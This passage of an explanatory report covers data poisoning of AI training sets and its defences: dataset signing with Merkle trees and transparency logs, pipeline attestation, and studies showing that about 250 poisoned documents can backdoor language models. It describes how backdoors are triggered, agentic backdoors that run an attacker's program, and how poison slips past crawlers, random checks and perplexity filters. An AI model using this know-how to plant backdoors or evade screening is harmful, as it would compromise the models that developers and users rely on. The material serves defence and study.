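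General web crawls lack the editors that these defences rely on. If the hobbyist puts false advice on his own page about bicycle locks, nobody else can revert it, and he can leave it up until the crawler arrives instead of timing the change. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Common Crawl may have a similar timing weakness, but they don't discuss it in the appendix where they promise to. Such a weakness would matter mainly for forums and wikis, where moderators remove bad posts.

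A crawl also has no trusted first copy to check the page against, and addresses new to the archive have no earlier version at all. Even when an older version exists, the size of the difference proves little, because honest owners also rewrite whole pages and an attacker may need to change only the name of the recommended lock.

The remaining check is whether many websites agree. Carlini and colleagues mention it only as a possibility and leave the details to future work. The NSA guidance recommends that users of web-crawled data rely on such methods, but it doesn't specify how many sites are enough and cites no test of the idea.

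The developer first has to decide what counts as agreement. Matching an image and its caption is fairly simple, but two pages can recommend the same lock in different words. Software that groups pages by meaning will make mistakes and might count a page that warns against the lock as support for it. Carlini and colleagues note that any solution depends on how the developer processes the pages for training.

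He also has to count independent sources, which is harder than counting domains. The paper compares the problem to reaching consensus in a blockchain, where one person may pose as many participants. Domains are cheap, as the study of image datasets showed, and propaganda networks already repeat the same claims across many sites. Innocent copying can also inflate the count. If the false sentence about locks gets into a Wikipedia snapshot, every site that republishes Wikipedia from that snapshot will repeat it. A simple count would include each copy as a separate source, though all of them come from one ten-minute edit.

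A strict rule requiring agreement between sites would also discard accurate information that only one site has. If the hobbyist is the first to discover that a popular lock opens with a pen, his warning fails the test until others repeat it, while the manufacturer's claim that the lock is secure passes because hundreds of shops have copied it. It is therefore better to use agreement to decide which claims to examine than to decide which to keep.

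The NSA guidance advises organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. That may be reasonable for a company training a small model for one task, but it is hardly practical for developers of general language models, who depend on web text.

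## Signing a dataset: OpenSSF Model Signing, Sigstore and signed pipelines

Nobody can vouch for a raw web crawl, but developers also train on smaller datasets that someone has examined. They need to know that the files they train on are the ones that person approved. Suppose a cycling club publishes 10,000 photos of bicycle locks, with a spreadsheet that labels each lock "secure" or "insecure", and a bicycle shop wants to train an image classifier on them. The files go from the club's laptop to a sharing site and then spend months in the shop's storage. At any point, someone could change "insecure" to "secure" in a few rows.

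### From files to a verified training run

The club can protect the whole route with a signed manifest.

1. Its software computes a SHA-256 hash of every file in the folder, including the spreadsheet.
2. The software writes each file's path and hash into a manifest.
3. The club signs the manifest. One signature covers the whole list, so nobody can alter, add or remove a line without invalidating it.
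4. The software enters the signature in a public transparency log and receives a proof that the entry is there.
5. Before training, the shop's software checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log proof. It then hashes the files it is about to load and compares the results with the manifest.
6. If a hash differs, or the folder contains a file that isn't on the list, the software aborts the training run.

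*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a format for such manifests from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that works on the security of open-source software. The signature goes in a separate file, so the club doesn't have to modify or repackage its photos. Despite its name, the format can cover datasets as well as model weights and configuration files, all under a single signature. It also has an optional section for notes, but the paper lists support for this as still to come.

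The accompanying software has one command for signing and another for verifying. The shop still has to build the check into its training script and stop the run if the check fails. The script should verify the files immediately before loading them, because an intruder could change them after an earlier check.

### Signing with an account instead of a key

With traditional signing, the club would create a private key and keep it secret for years. If a volunteer lost a laptop containing the key, whoever found it could sign datasets in the club's name, and the club would have to tell every user to stop trusting the key. Google, which helped develop the signing software, argues that the average developer doesn't want to manage keys.

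Sigstore, a free set of signing tools and services, lets people sign with an account they already have. The volunteer logs in through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind "sign in with Google" buttons. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the volunteer's identity to a new public key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore stores the signature and certificate in its transparency log, so the shop can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. An automated training job can sign the same way, under its own identity.

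The shop has to specify whose signature it expects, by giving both the identity and the login provider. Otherwise a stranger could alter the labels, sign the result under his own name and pass the check.

Someone who takes over the volunteer's account can still sign as the club. The false signature then appears in the log, but the club has to check the log to find it. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* recommends that signers monitor the log for their own identity, and mentions a monitoring program under development.

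The OpenSSF format doesn't require Sigstore. A company can use its own certificates, ordinary keys or a private copy of the Sigstore services. It then avoids publishing its signing activity, but outsiders can't inspect a private log.

### How far datasets have come

Version 1.0 of the signing software appeared in April 2025. The announcements from OpenSSF, Google and Sigstore all described dataset signing as a later extension. In a talk that July, *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025), the project's lead described how to extend the software to cover datasets and other files in a single manifest. The published format also mentions datasets.

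The club should be able to sign its photos with the existing software, which hashes a folder and its subfolders regardless of whether the files contain weights or pictures. Signing has been adopted more widely for software packages and models than for datasets. Sigstore lists signing at the software repositories PyPI (November 2024) and Maven Central (January 2025), and model signing in NVIDIA's NGC catalogue (July 2025), but no dataset library. As of May 2026, the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* package still uses a language model in its example of signing with a private key.

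By late 2026, dataset signing is technically available but not yet routine. The club can't count on a sharing site to display its signature, or on the shop's training software to check for one.

### One flipped label in a Merkle tree

If someone changes a label, the manifest shows that the spreadsheet has changed but not which row. A Merkle tree can locate the change. To build one, software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The club signs only the root.

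The table shows a tree for four locks before and after someone changes the label of lock 3. The short hashes are invented, since real SHA-256 hashes are 64 hexadecimal characters long.

| Part of the tree | Computed from | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | photo 1, "secure" | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Leaf 2 | photo 2, "insecure" | 40b9 | 40b9 |
| Leaf 3 | photo 3, "insecure" (changed to "secure") | e25a | **9d03** |
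| Leaf 4 | photo 4, "secure" | 16f8 | 16f8 |
| Left branch | leaves 1 and 2 | b3d7 | b3d7 |
| Right branch | leaves 3 and 4 | 58ac | **c461** |
| Root | left and right branches | f09e | **2b75** |

The new root doesn't match the one the club signed, so the shop's software stops. If the shop also has the club's original tree, it can find the changed record by following the hashes that differ, from the root to the right-hand branch and then to leaf 3.

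The tree also provides a short proof that a record belongs to the dataset. To prove that lock 3 was in the original dataset with the label "insecure", the club supplies the record, leaf 4 and the left branch. The shop hashes the record to get leaf 3, combines it with leaf 4 to get the right branch, and combines the two branches to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the record was in the original dataset.

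A proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for a million records, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the 20 hashes take 640 bytes, whereas a complete list of a million hashes would take 32 megabytes.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes using this for whole training corpora. A developer would sign the root for all documents in a corpus, and could later prove to an auditor that the corpus included a particular document, without revealing the others. The proposal is one person's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, so nobody has to follow it. It is due to expire on 2 October 2026.

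The proof is less useful to someone who suspects poisoning, because they often need to confirm that a known bad page is absent from a supplier's corpus. An ordinary Merkle tree offers no short proof of absence. Sorting the leaves by hash, which Sharif's draft doesn't mention, would solve this because the supplier could show the two adjacent leaves between which the missing page's hash would fall.

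### Catching a maintainer who publishes two versions

Suppose the club's data manager takes a bribe from a lock maker. He publishes the honest dataset for everyone else, but gives the bicycle shop a version that labels all of the maker's locks "secure". He signs both manifests, so both signatures are valid, and the shop has no reason to compare its copy with anyone else's.

With a transparency log, he can't do this without leaving evidence. The shop's software accepts a manifest only with proof that the log contains its signature, so he has to log the altered version too. The log then permanently contains two entries under his identity, and anyone who monitors it can ask why.

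The log's operator could try to help him by showing the shop one log and everybody else another. The defence is again a Merkle tree, with the log's entries as its leaves and a root that the operator signs. Different logs have different roots, so the shop can expose the trick by comparing its root with another user's.

Logging makes such split-view attacks detectable, though Google writes that it makes them impossible. To detect one, somebody has to examine the log entries and distinguish a secret second version from an ordinary update, which is much easier if each manifest includes the dataset's name and version number.

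### Forty-eight truck labels

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tests how much damage a few changed labels can do and proposes a signed pipeline to prevent it. The experiment used about 9,600 recordings of traffic at Melbourne intersections, 84% of them of cars and under 3% of trucks. Dahme trained a small neural network to recognise vehicle types by sound. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the data, the network classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

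Dahme explains this with a simple bound. If an attack damages only one class, and that class makes up a fraction β of the data, overall accuracy can fall by at most β. For trucks the limit is about 2.7 percentage points, a drop that a developer could mistake for normal variation between training runs. The bound holds for any classifier tested on data with the same mix of classes.

The measurements are less convincing. They come from a single-author preprint with three training runs per setting, which reports 192 relabelled trucks in its largest attack although the training set contained only about 182. The unchanged accuracy is also suspicious. If the clean network had classified nearly all trucks correctly, misclassifying 96% of them would have reduced overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Accuracy didn't fall at all, so the clean network may already have been misclassifying most trucks,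 for instance as buses. In that case, the 95.7% overstates the harm the attack did.

In the proposed defence, each stage of the pipeline signs its output and the next stage verifies it before starting work. Once the recordings are ready for training, the software builds a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers a recording's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files. Changing one label changes the root, so the training program aborts. Dahme implemented the check but does not report how long signing takes.

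The proposal would catch an intruder who edits the label file after it is signed. But Dahme also lists a compromised labelling company among the possible attackers, and a company that supplies false labels before the first signature would pass every check. The paper concludes that cryptographic checks are the only reliable defences, but according to its own table of controls, measuring accuracy separately for each class would catch the label attack. This takes less work than signing and would also catch the dishonest labelling company, provided that someone else labelled the test set.

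### Signing each step

The shop will rarely train on the club's files exactly as they arrived. It may crop the photos, remove duplicates and set some aside for testing, and then the original hashes no longer match. The shop could sign its own version, but that signature wouldn't show that the new files came from the club's.

Software developers have a similar problem when they turn source code into a program. Google (2023) suggested borrowing their solution, a specification called SLSA. Under SLSA, the system that builds a program signs a record of all the inputs and how it built the program from them. For the shop, the record for cropping would contain the hashes of the photos before and after, and identify the script that cropped them.

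*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that signs a record of each step in a machine-learning pipeline. A program running alongside each step hashes all inputs and outputs, notes the settings and signs the record. Each record includes the hash of the previous step's record, so an auditor can trace the finished model back to the original data. The records go into a transparency log adapted from Sigstore's.

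A signed record isn't much use if the company running the computers can lie about what ran on them. Atlas therefore runs the pipeline in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose hardware can sign a statement identifying the software running there. If a cloud provider secretly changes the cropping script, the statement won't match the script the shop expected. Before a step starts, a verification service checks who signed the inputs, whether their hashes match the expected values and whether the earlier steps ran as planned.

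The team tested Atlas while fine-tuning two existing models, the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, and storing earlier verification results cut the time for later checks by up to half. The paper describes these measurements as preliminary and gives few details. The hardware protection was also incomplete, because support for graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training large models, was still limited. The security analysis is based on the design, and the paper reports no test attacks on the prototype.

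Atlas writes its records in the format of C2PA, the coalition behind the content credentials that some cameras and editing programs attach to photos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to use these credentials for training data. A single-file dataset needs only one credential with the file's hash. For a folder, the publisher makes a top-level credential that lists each file as an ingredient. Photos in the folder may also have their own credentials, perhaps from the camera. Text and binary datasets have no place for an embedded credential, so the publisher puts it in a separate file that points to the data.

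The guidance also recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation sets, because an attacker can poison a model without altering any photo, by changing which set the photos are in. For example, someone could move every picture of a weak lock from the training set to the test set. C2PA suggests that these credentials would let people prove that the developer hadn't cherry-picked the sets. But a credential only identifies the files in each set, so an outsider would need the files themselves to judge whether the division was fair.

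Compression is easier to handle. The credential for an unpacked dataset can list the compressed file as its ingredient. If the compression loses no information, anyone can unpack the file again and check that the result matches the dataset.

### Checking data while they load

Hashing takes time, and developers may skip a check that slows down training. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that a CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their system, Sentry, hashes the model or data on the GPU as it arrives. For models, its fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU.

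Datasets pose an extra problem because training programs shuffle the records, and an ordinary hash of the whole dataset depends on their order. Sentry therefore computes a hash *h* for each record and adds the results:

total = *h*(record 1) + *h*(record 2) + … + *h*(record *N*), modulo *q*

Here *q* is a fixed number that keeps the total from growing. The order of the records doesn't affect the sum. Sentry keeps a separate total for each supplier's records, even when records from different suppliers are mixed together, and at the end compares it with the total the supplier signed.

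Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 small photos and 40,000 short texts. With 32 records loaded at a time, authentication took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing the photos and 5% for the texts. With a conventional method on an ordinary processor, it took 41% for the photos and 76% for the texts. These percentages exclude training itself, so the effect on a whole training run would be smaller. Going from one supplier to 128 added 15% to the authentication time, and the stored hashes and supplier names took up 5% to 6.5% more space. Both datasets are tiny compared with a language model's corpus of trillions of tokens.

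Sentry's total is ready only after every record has passed through, so the model may already have trained on a poisoned photo when the check fails. The developer then has to discard the weights as well as the data. To avoid this, the developer could verify the whole dataset once before training and use Sentry to catch changes on later passes.

Sentry may also miss changed labels in the lock dataset. As the paper describes it, Sentry hashes the raw image and stores the label beside the hash. Replacing a photo would change the total, but changing only its label from "insecure" to "secure" apparently would not. Dahme's tree avoids this by including the label in each leaf, and Sentry could do the same with almost no overhead. A sum is also easier to forge than an ordinary hash of the same length, because an attacker can try many combinations of altered records until their hashes add up to the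 old total. The paper's tests measure speed and memory use but not resistance to forgery.

### What governments ask for

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand recommends signing the original data and any revisions and storing them in an append-only database, so that no single person can alter the data undetected. The agencies want signatures on fine-tuning data and human feedback as well as on the main training corpus. If the shop crops a photo and keeps the result, it should store the cropped version as a new entry and document the change.

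The agencies also advise using signatures that can resist attacks by quantum computers. For most of today's signatures, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key and then forge old manifests. Dahme's pipeline uses ML-DSA, a newer signature standard that should resist this. Sharif's draft uses an older kind of signature and leaves replacing it to a future version. The difference hardly matters for a dataset that a company will use once and delete, but records that have to prove a model's origins in the 2040s should use the newer kind.

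The guidance also suggests that buyers consider requiring formal certification that a dataset contains no known compromised data. A signature shows who gave that assurance, but the assurance doesn't cover poisoned data that nobody has discovered yet.

This guidance is voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. The article doesn't prescribe hashes or signatures, so a company could use other methods if it can show that they suit the risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

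Sharif's draft maps Article 15 to its signatures on a model's answers and doesn't connect the article to training data. Signed answers may help with other parts of the article, but they don't protect against poisoned data, because a poisoned model's answers would carry valid signatures too.

### Poison with a valid signature

The club's signature, like the checksum on a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot, can't reveal an error made before signing, such as a label that a volunteer falsified for money. Sharif's example of a signed record includes a field, set to zero, for the number of documents that a poison screening flagged. The signature would prove that the developer claimed this, but not that the screening was effective.

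Signing also doesn't stop a signer from lying. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) makes this explicit. The user first decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature, and can reduce that trust if a claim turns out to be false. This is reasonable for a marketplace with many repeated transactions, but it doesn't protect users from a signer's first false claim.

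Insiders are a concern. Gan and Ghodsi cite a 2024 case in which ByteDance dismissed an intern for sabotaging an AI project. If employees have to sign each change under their own names, the company can trace any damage to the person responsible. But if the training job signs automatically under the company's name, anyone who can alter the job's code can get a valid signature for poisoned data. Google says its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A company can reduce the risk by requiring a second person to approve changes to the code.

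### Changed and deleted data

A record of a processing step, such as cropping photos, is hard to check unless someone else can repeat the step and get identical files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often this is possible for compressed language models, which many people run on their own computers. The original developer may sign the full model, but a third party usually makes the compressed copy and can validly sign it even if it contains a backdoor.

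None of 198 popular collections of such models recorded everything needed to reproduce the compressed file exactly. But for four collections that published their inputs, the researchers supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors.

The lesson from compressed models also applies to datasets. A developer who filters or crops data should record the script's version, its settings and any random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Scores from a neural classifier may still vary slightly between machines, so a document near the cut-off could pass on one and fail on another. For such steps, signing a list of the decisions is safer than expecting everyone to reproduce them.

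Deletion can also conflict with signed manifests and append-only storage. Suppose a photographer has a legal right to make the club remove his picture. The club can delete it and sign a new manifest, but checking the remaining files against the old manifest will fail. An append-only database of the photos themselves wouldn't allow the deletion. The NSA guidance acknowledges that organisations may need to delete old material, but doesn't explain how to reconcile this with an append-only record.

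The club can keep the photos in ordinary storage and put only hashes and signatures in the permanent record. After deleting the photo, it can leave that photo's leaf hash in the old Merkle tree, so the proofs for all other photos still work. Sentry's method also makes the new version easy to compute, because the club only has to subtract one hash from the total.

Someone who finds the hash of a phone number can recover the number by hashing every possible one until the result matches, whereas the hash of a photo reveals practically nothing about it. The club should therefore add a long, secret random number to each short record before hashing it, and delete that number with the record. It should also sign a note of who ordered each deletion and why, because an attacker may want to remove the photos that show a lock failing, and without a note this would look the same as a lawful deletion.

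### Checks that nobody runs

Signing helps only if the shop verifies the signature, and most of the scripts for downloading celebrity faces ignored the hashes that came with the data. Sigstore's developers want to build signing into machine-learning software so that it happens automatically when a developer saves a model. They also suggest that sharing sites verify signatures at upload and display the result. Users could then rely on the site's check, but an intruder who controls the site could display a passing result next to altered files, so the shop should verify the signature itself for anything important.

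Signed records are still useful if developers discover the poison only after training. Suppose the club learns that a volunteer deliberately mislabelled 48 photos. If every developer had kept a signed record of which manifest each training run used, they could find and withdraw the affected models without retesting the others. Maruseac describes such searches as a goal, including finding models trained on a poisoned dataset before companies deploy them. Developers have to create these records during training, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the finished weights.

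## Two hundred and fifty documents: why a small share of poison is enough

A signature can't reveal poison that was already in the data, so it matters how much poison an attacker needs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors with 0.1% of the data. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) still set the amounts of poison as percentages in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*

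On that assumption, large models are hard to poison because they train on so much text. Poisoning 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Poisoning the same share of the 5.93 trillion tokens used to train *Olmo 3* would take about 3.5 million.

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that contradicts the assumption that larger corpora take more documents to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their corpora grew, and found that 250 were enough at every size they tried.

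### Seventy-two models

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing power. To separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of model size, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

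The backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during training. A backdoor that switches off refusals can be measured only after the developer has trained the model to refuse.

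The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly degraded by then. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

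The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a 22-fold difference. Yet the smallest model was the least affected. Charts published by Anthropic show its perplexity rising by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. With 500 documents, the increases were similar across all four sizes.

The charts also show that the backdoor appeared after a model had seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, when perplexity, until then low, climbed steeply. Doubling the clean text hardly changed this count. In the larger models, perplexity began to climb after only 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so slightly more than 100 might have been enough for them. The team didn't test any totals between 100 and 250, so 250 was enough but not necessarily the minimum.

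### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point of its original training, using data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched languages about equally often, regardless of the percentage.

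However, that number was much higher than 250. In a related test, the model needed about four fully poisoned batches, or roughly 4,100 samples. (A batch is the group of samples the training program processes before each adjustment of the weights.) Packing poison into a few batches is inefficient, perhaps because the model needs several successive adjustments to learn the behaviour, so an attacker who spread the samples out more might need fewer. Still, the number of poisoned samples needed, though constant as the corpus grows, can differ a lot between behaviours and training set-ups.

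In fine-tuning, a few dozen examples can be enough. The team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones. For an 80% success rate, the curve gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that a different choice of permitted functions could have produced a different formula, so the exact formula deserves little weight.

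Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German gave a similar result. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, mattered more than dataset size. Raising it 16-fold cut the required number from 90 to 20.

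### How well the backdoor lasts

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors but did not always remove them. In Pythia, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In Llama, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

Training against the specific behaviour worked faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But developers can choose such examples only if they have some idea of what the attacker planted. The team didn't put the 72 main models through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether their backdoors would have reached users.

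Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used three further stages of clean training to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

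With 0.1% poison and a trigger that can occur naturally on the victim's computer, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The rates for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

The 0.1% dose amounts to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents containing the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents were short, so they contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250. The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why a similar amount of poison had a much weaker effect, but the more complex behaviour and the additional clean training are plausible reasons.

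Hu's results therefore support the worry that backdoors can survive normal training, but they don't show that 250 documents would be enough for a dangerous one. They also don't directly test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training corpus grows, because all three models trained on the same amount of text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the gibberish experiment doesn't prove an attacker could make a frontier model leak data with 250 documents.

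### Larger models

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives attackers more places to insert the same number of documents. Larger models may also learn more from each poisoned example. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

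The pattern isn't consistent, though. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted several backdoors in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked well at most sizes, including 70 billion, but had a success rate of only 2% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Another, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, worked at 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion. None of these 2026 studies repeats the 250-document experiment by training a model with more than 13 billion parameters from scratch.

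### Why clean text dilutes a trigger so little

Clean documents almost never contain a rare trigger, so adding more of them gives the model almost no examples that contradict the poison. This probably explains much of the result, but not why so few poisoned examples are enough.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation by analysing a very simple classifier exactly. They calculate how strong a trigger must be, for example how visible a mark on an image, when the attacker controls only a small share π of the data. If the model uses fixed features, the required strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2). If it learns its own features, as modern networks do, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4), so an attacker who cuts his share to a hundredth needs a trigger about three times as strong, rather than ten times. But the theory doesn't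 predict that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough, because the trigger must still get stronger as the share shrinks, and Souly's team used the same trigger in every corpus.

The percentage may still matter when clean text contradicts the poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They kept the percentage of poison fixed, so the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The preference shifted by a similar amount at every size. If only the count mattered, the larger models should have shifted more, unless the effect had already reached its maximum. Ordinary text about aircraft makers probably counteracts this kind of poison, but it has no effect on a made-up trigger.

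The same study found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after instruction tuning, the opposite of Hu's result. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

The percentage of corrupted data also remains useful for studying general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the share of corrupted tokens, and finds that this sensitivity depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed.

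### Getting the documents into the corpus

Souly's team added the poisoned documents directly to the corpus, but a real attacker would have to get them past a crawler and filters. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main difficulty. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page got into the corpus could make that page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds that a poisoned comment on someone else's website would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They then replaced real comments with poison in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through filters from the *Olmo 3* pipeline. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance for a page chosen at random, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000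 pages to place 250 comments.

That overstates the work in one respect, because the attacker can see which pages have comment sections and, by the same figures, would need to post on only about 6,300 of them. But the estimate also assumes that every comment section is open to automated posting, and many sites require an account or remove spam. The comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in Souly's documents. Getting 250 comments into a corpus therefore doesn't mean the attack would work.

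### Checking documents at random

A fixed count makes random checks much less useful. Suppose a developer has a corpus of 260 billion tokens, divided into 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of them are poisoned. If he examines a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the corpus, his chance of finding at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)^250

The table compares this with the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the documents.

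| Documents checked | Chance with 250 poisoned | Chance with 260,000 poisoned (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 3,100,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

If the attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the corpus, the developer could check 3,000 random documents and have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, however large the corpus was. If the attacker needs only 250 documents, the developer has to check 1.2% of the corpus for the same chance, so the developer's work grows with the corpus while the attacker's stays the same. If that 1.2% is 3.1 million documents, one person reading a document a minute would need about 29 years of full-time work. For a corpus the size of the one in *Olmo 3*, it is about 71 million documents.

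These figures hold only if the reader recognises every poisoned document he sees. A reader who recognises only half of them has to read twice as many documents.

### Screening for suspicious documents

A developer who knows what the poison might look like can do much better. In Souly's experiment, most of each poisoned document was random tokens, which should have very high perplexity. The developer could score all 260 million documents with a small language model and set aside the 0.1% with the highest perplexity. If that group of 260,000 contained all 250 poisoned documents, checking about 3,100 of them at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developer could then search the whole corpus for that document's trigger and quarantine the other poisoned documents.

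Souly and colleagues didn't test such a filter. It would also flag many harmless documents, such as badly scanned books and tables of numbers, so the developer might have to set aside more than 0.1%. Even so, this kind of poison looks fairly easy to find.

The same filter would probably miss fluent poison. Hu and colleagues wrote most of their successful poison as ordinary technical prose, such as notes on software changes, stating the false rule as fact. In the largest model, this produced the 92.7% success rate, compared with 3.2% for mock conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before it runs them, because the malicious command has to appear at that point, whatever the training documents looked like.

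Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, which has a similar weakness. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims they had planted. Catching fluent medical falsehoods would therefore require checking their content. 250 documents are also too few to noticeably shift a corpus-wide average that a drift monitor might track.

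A developer might also fine-tune a small test model on a suspect batch of data to see what it learns. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows how this can fail. The team told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name Michael.

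In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appeared together, so the model could not learn from those lists alone which one went with German. The clean lists made the backdoor stronger by showing the same task without the name, although the model still needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn it. The team used small models and mostly fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, so the effect may not occur when a large model is trained from scratch.

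For fine-tuning data, at least, it would be safer to test a suspect batch together with the clean data the developer plans to use. Even then, the developer would see the German answers only if a test prompt happened to mention Michael.

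## Medical misinformation in a training corpus: source records and fact screening

Perplexity filters miss fluent false claims, so a developer can instead check where the text came from or what it claims. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried both on medical text in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They traced medical topics through a public training corpus, trained language models on a mix of that corpus and false medical articles, and tested a program that compares a model's answers with a database of medical facts.

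### Which sources outsiders can write to

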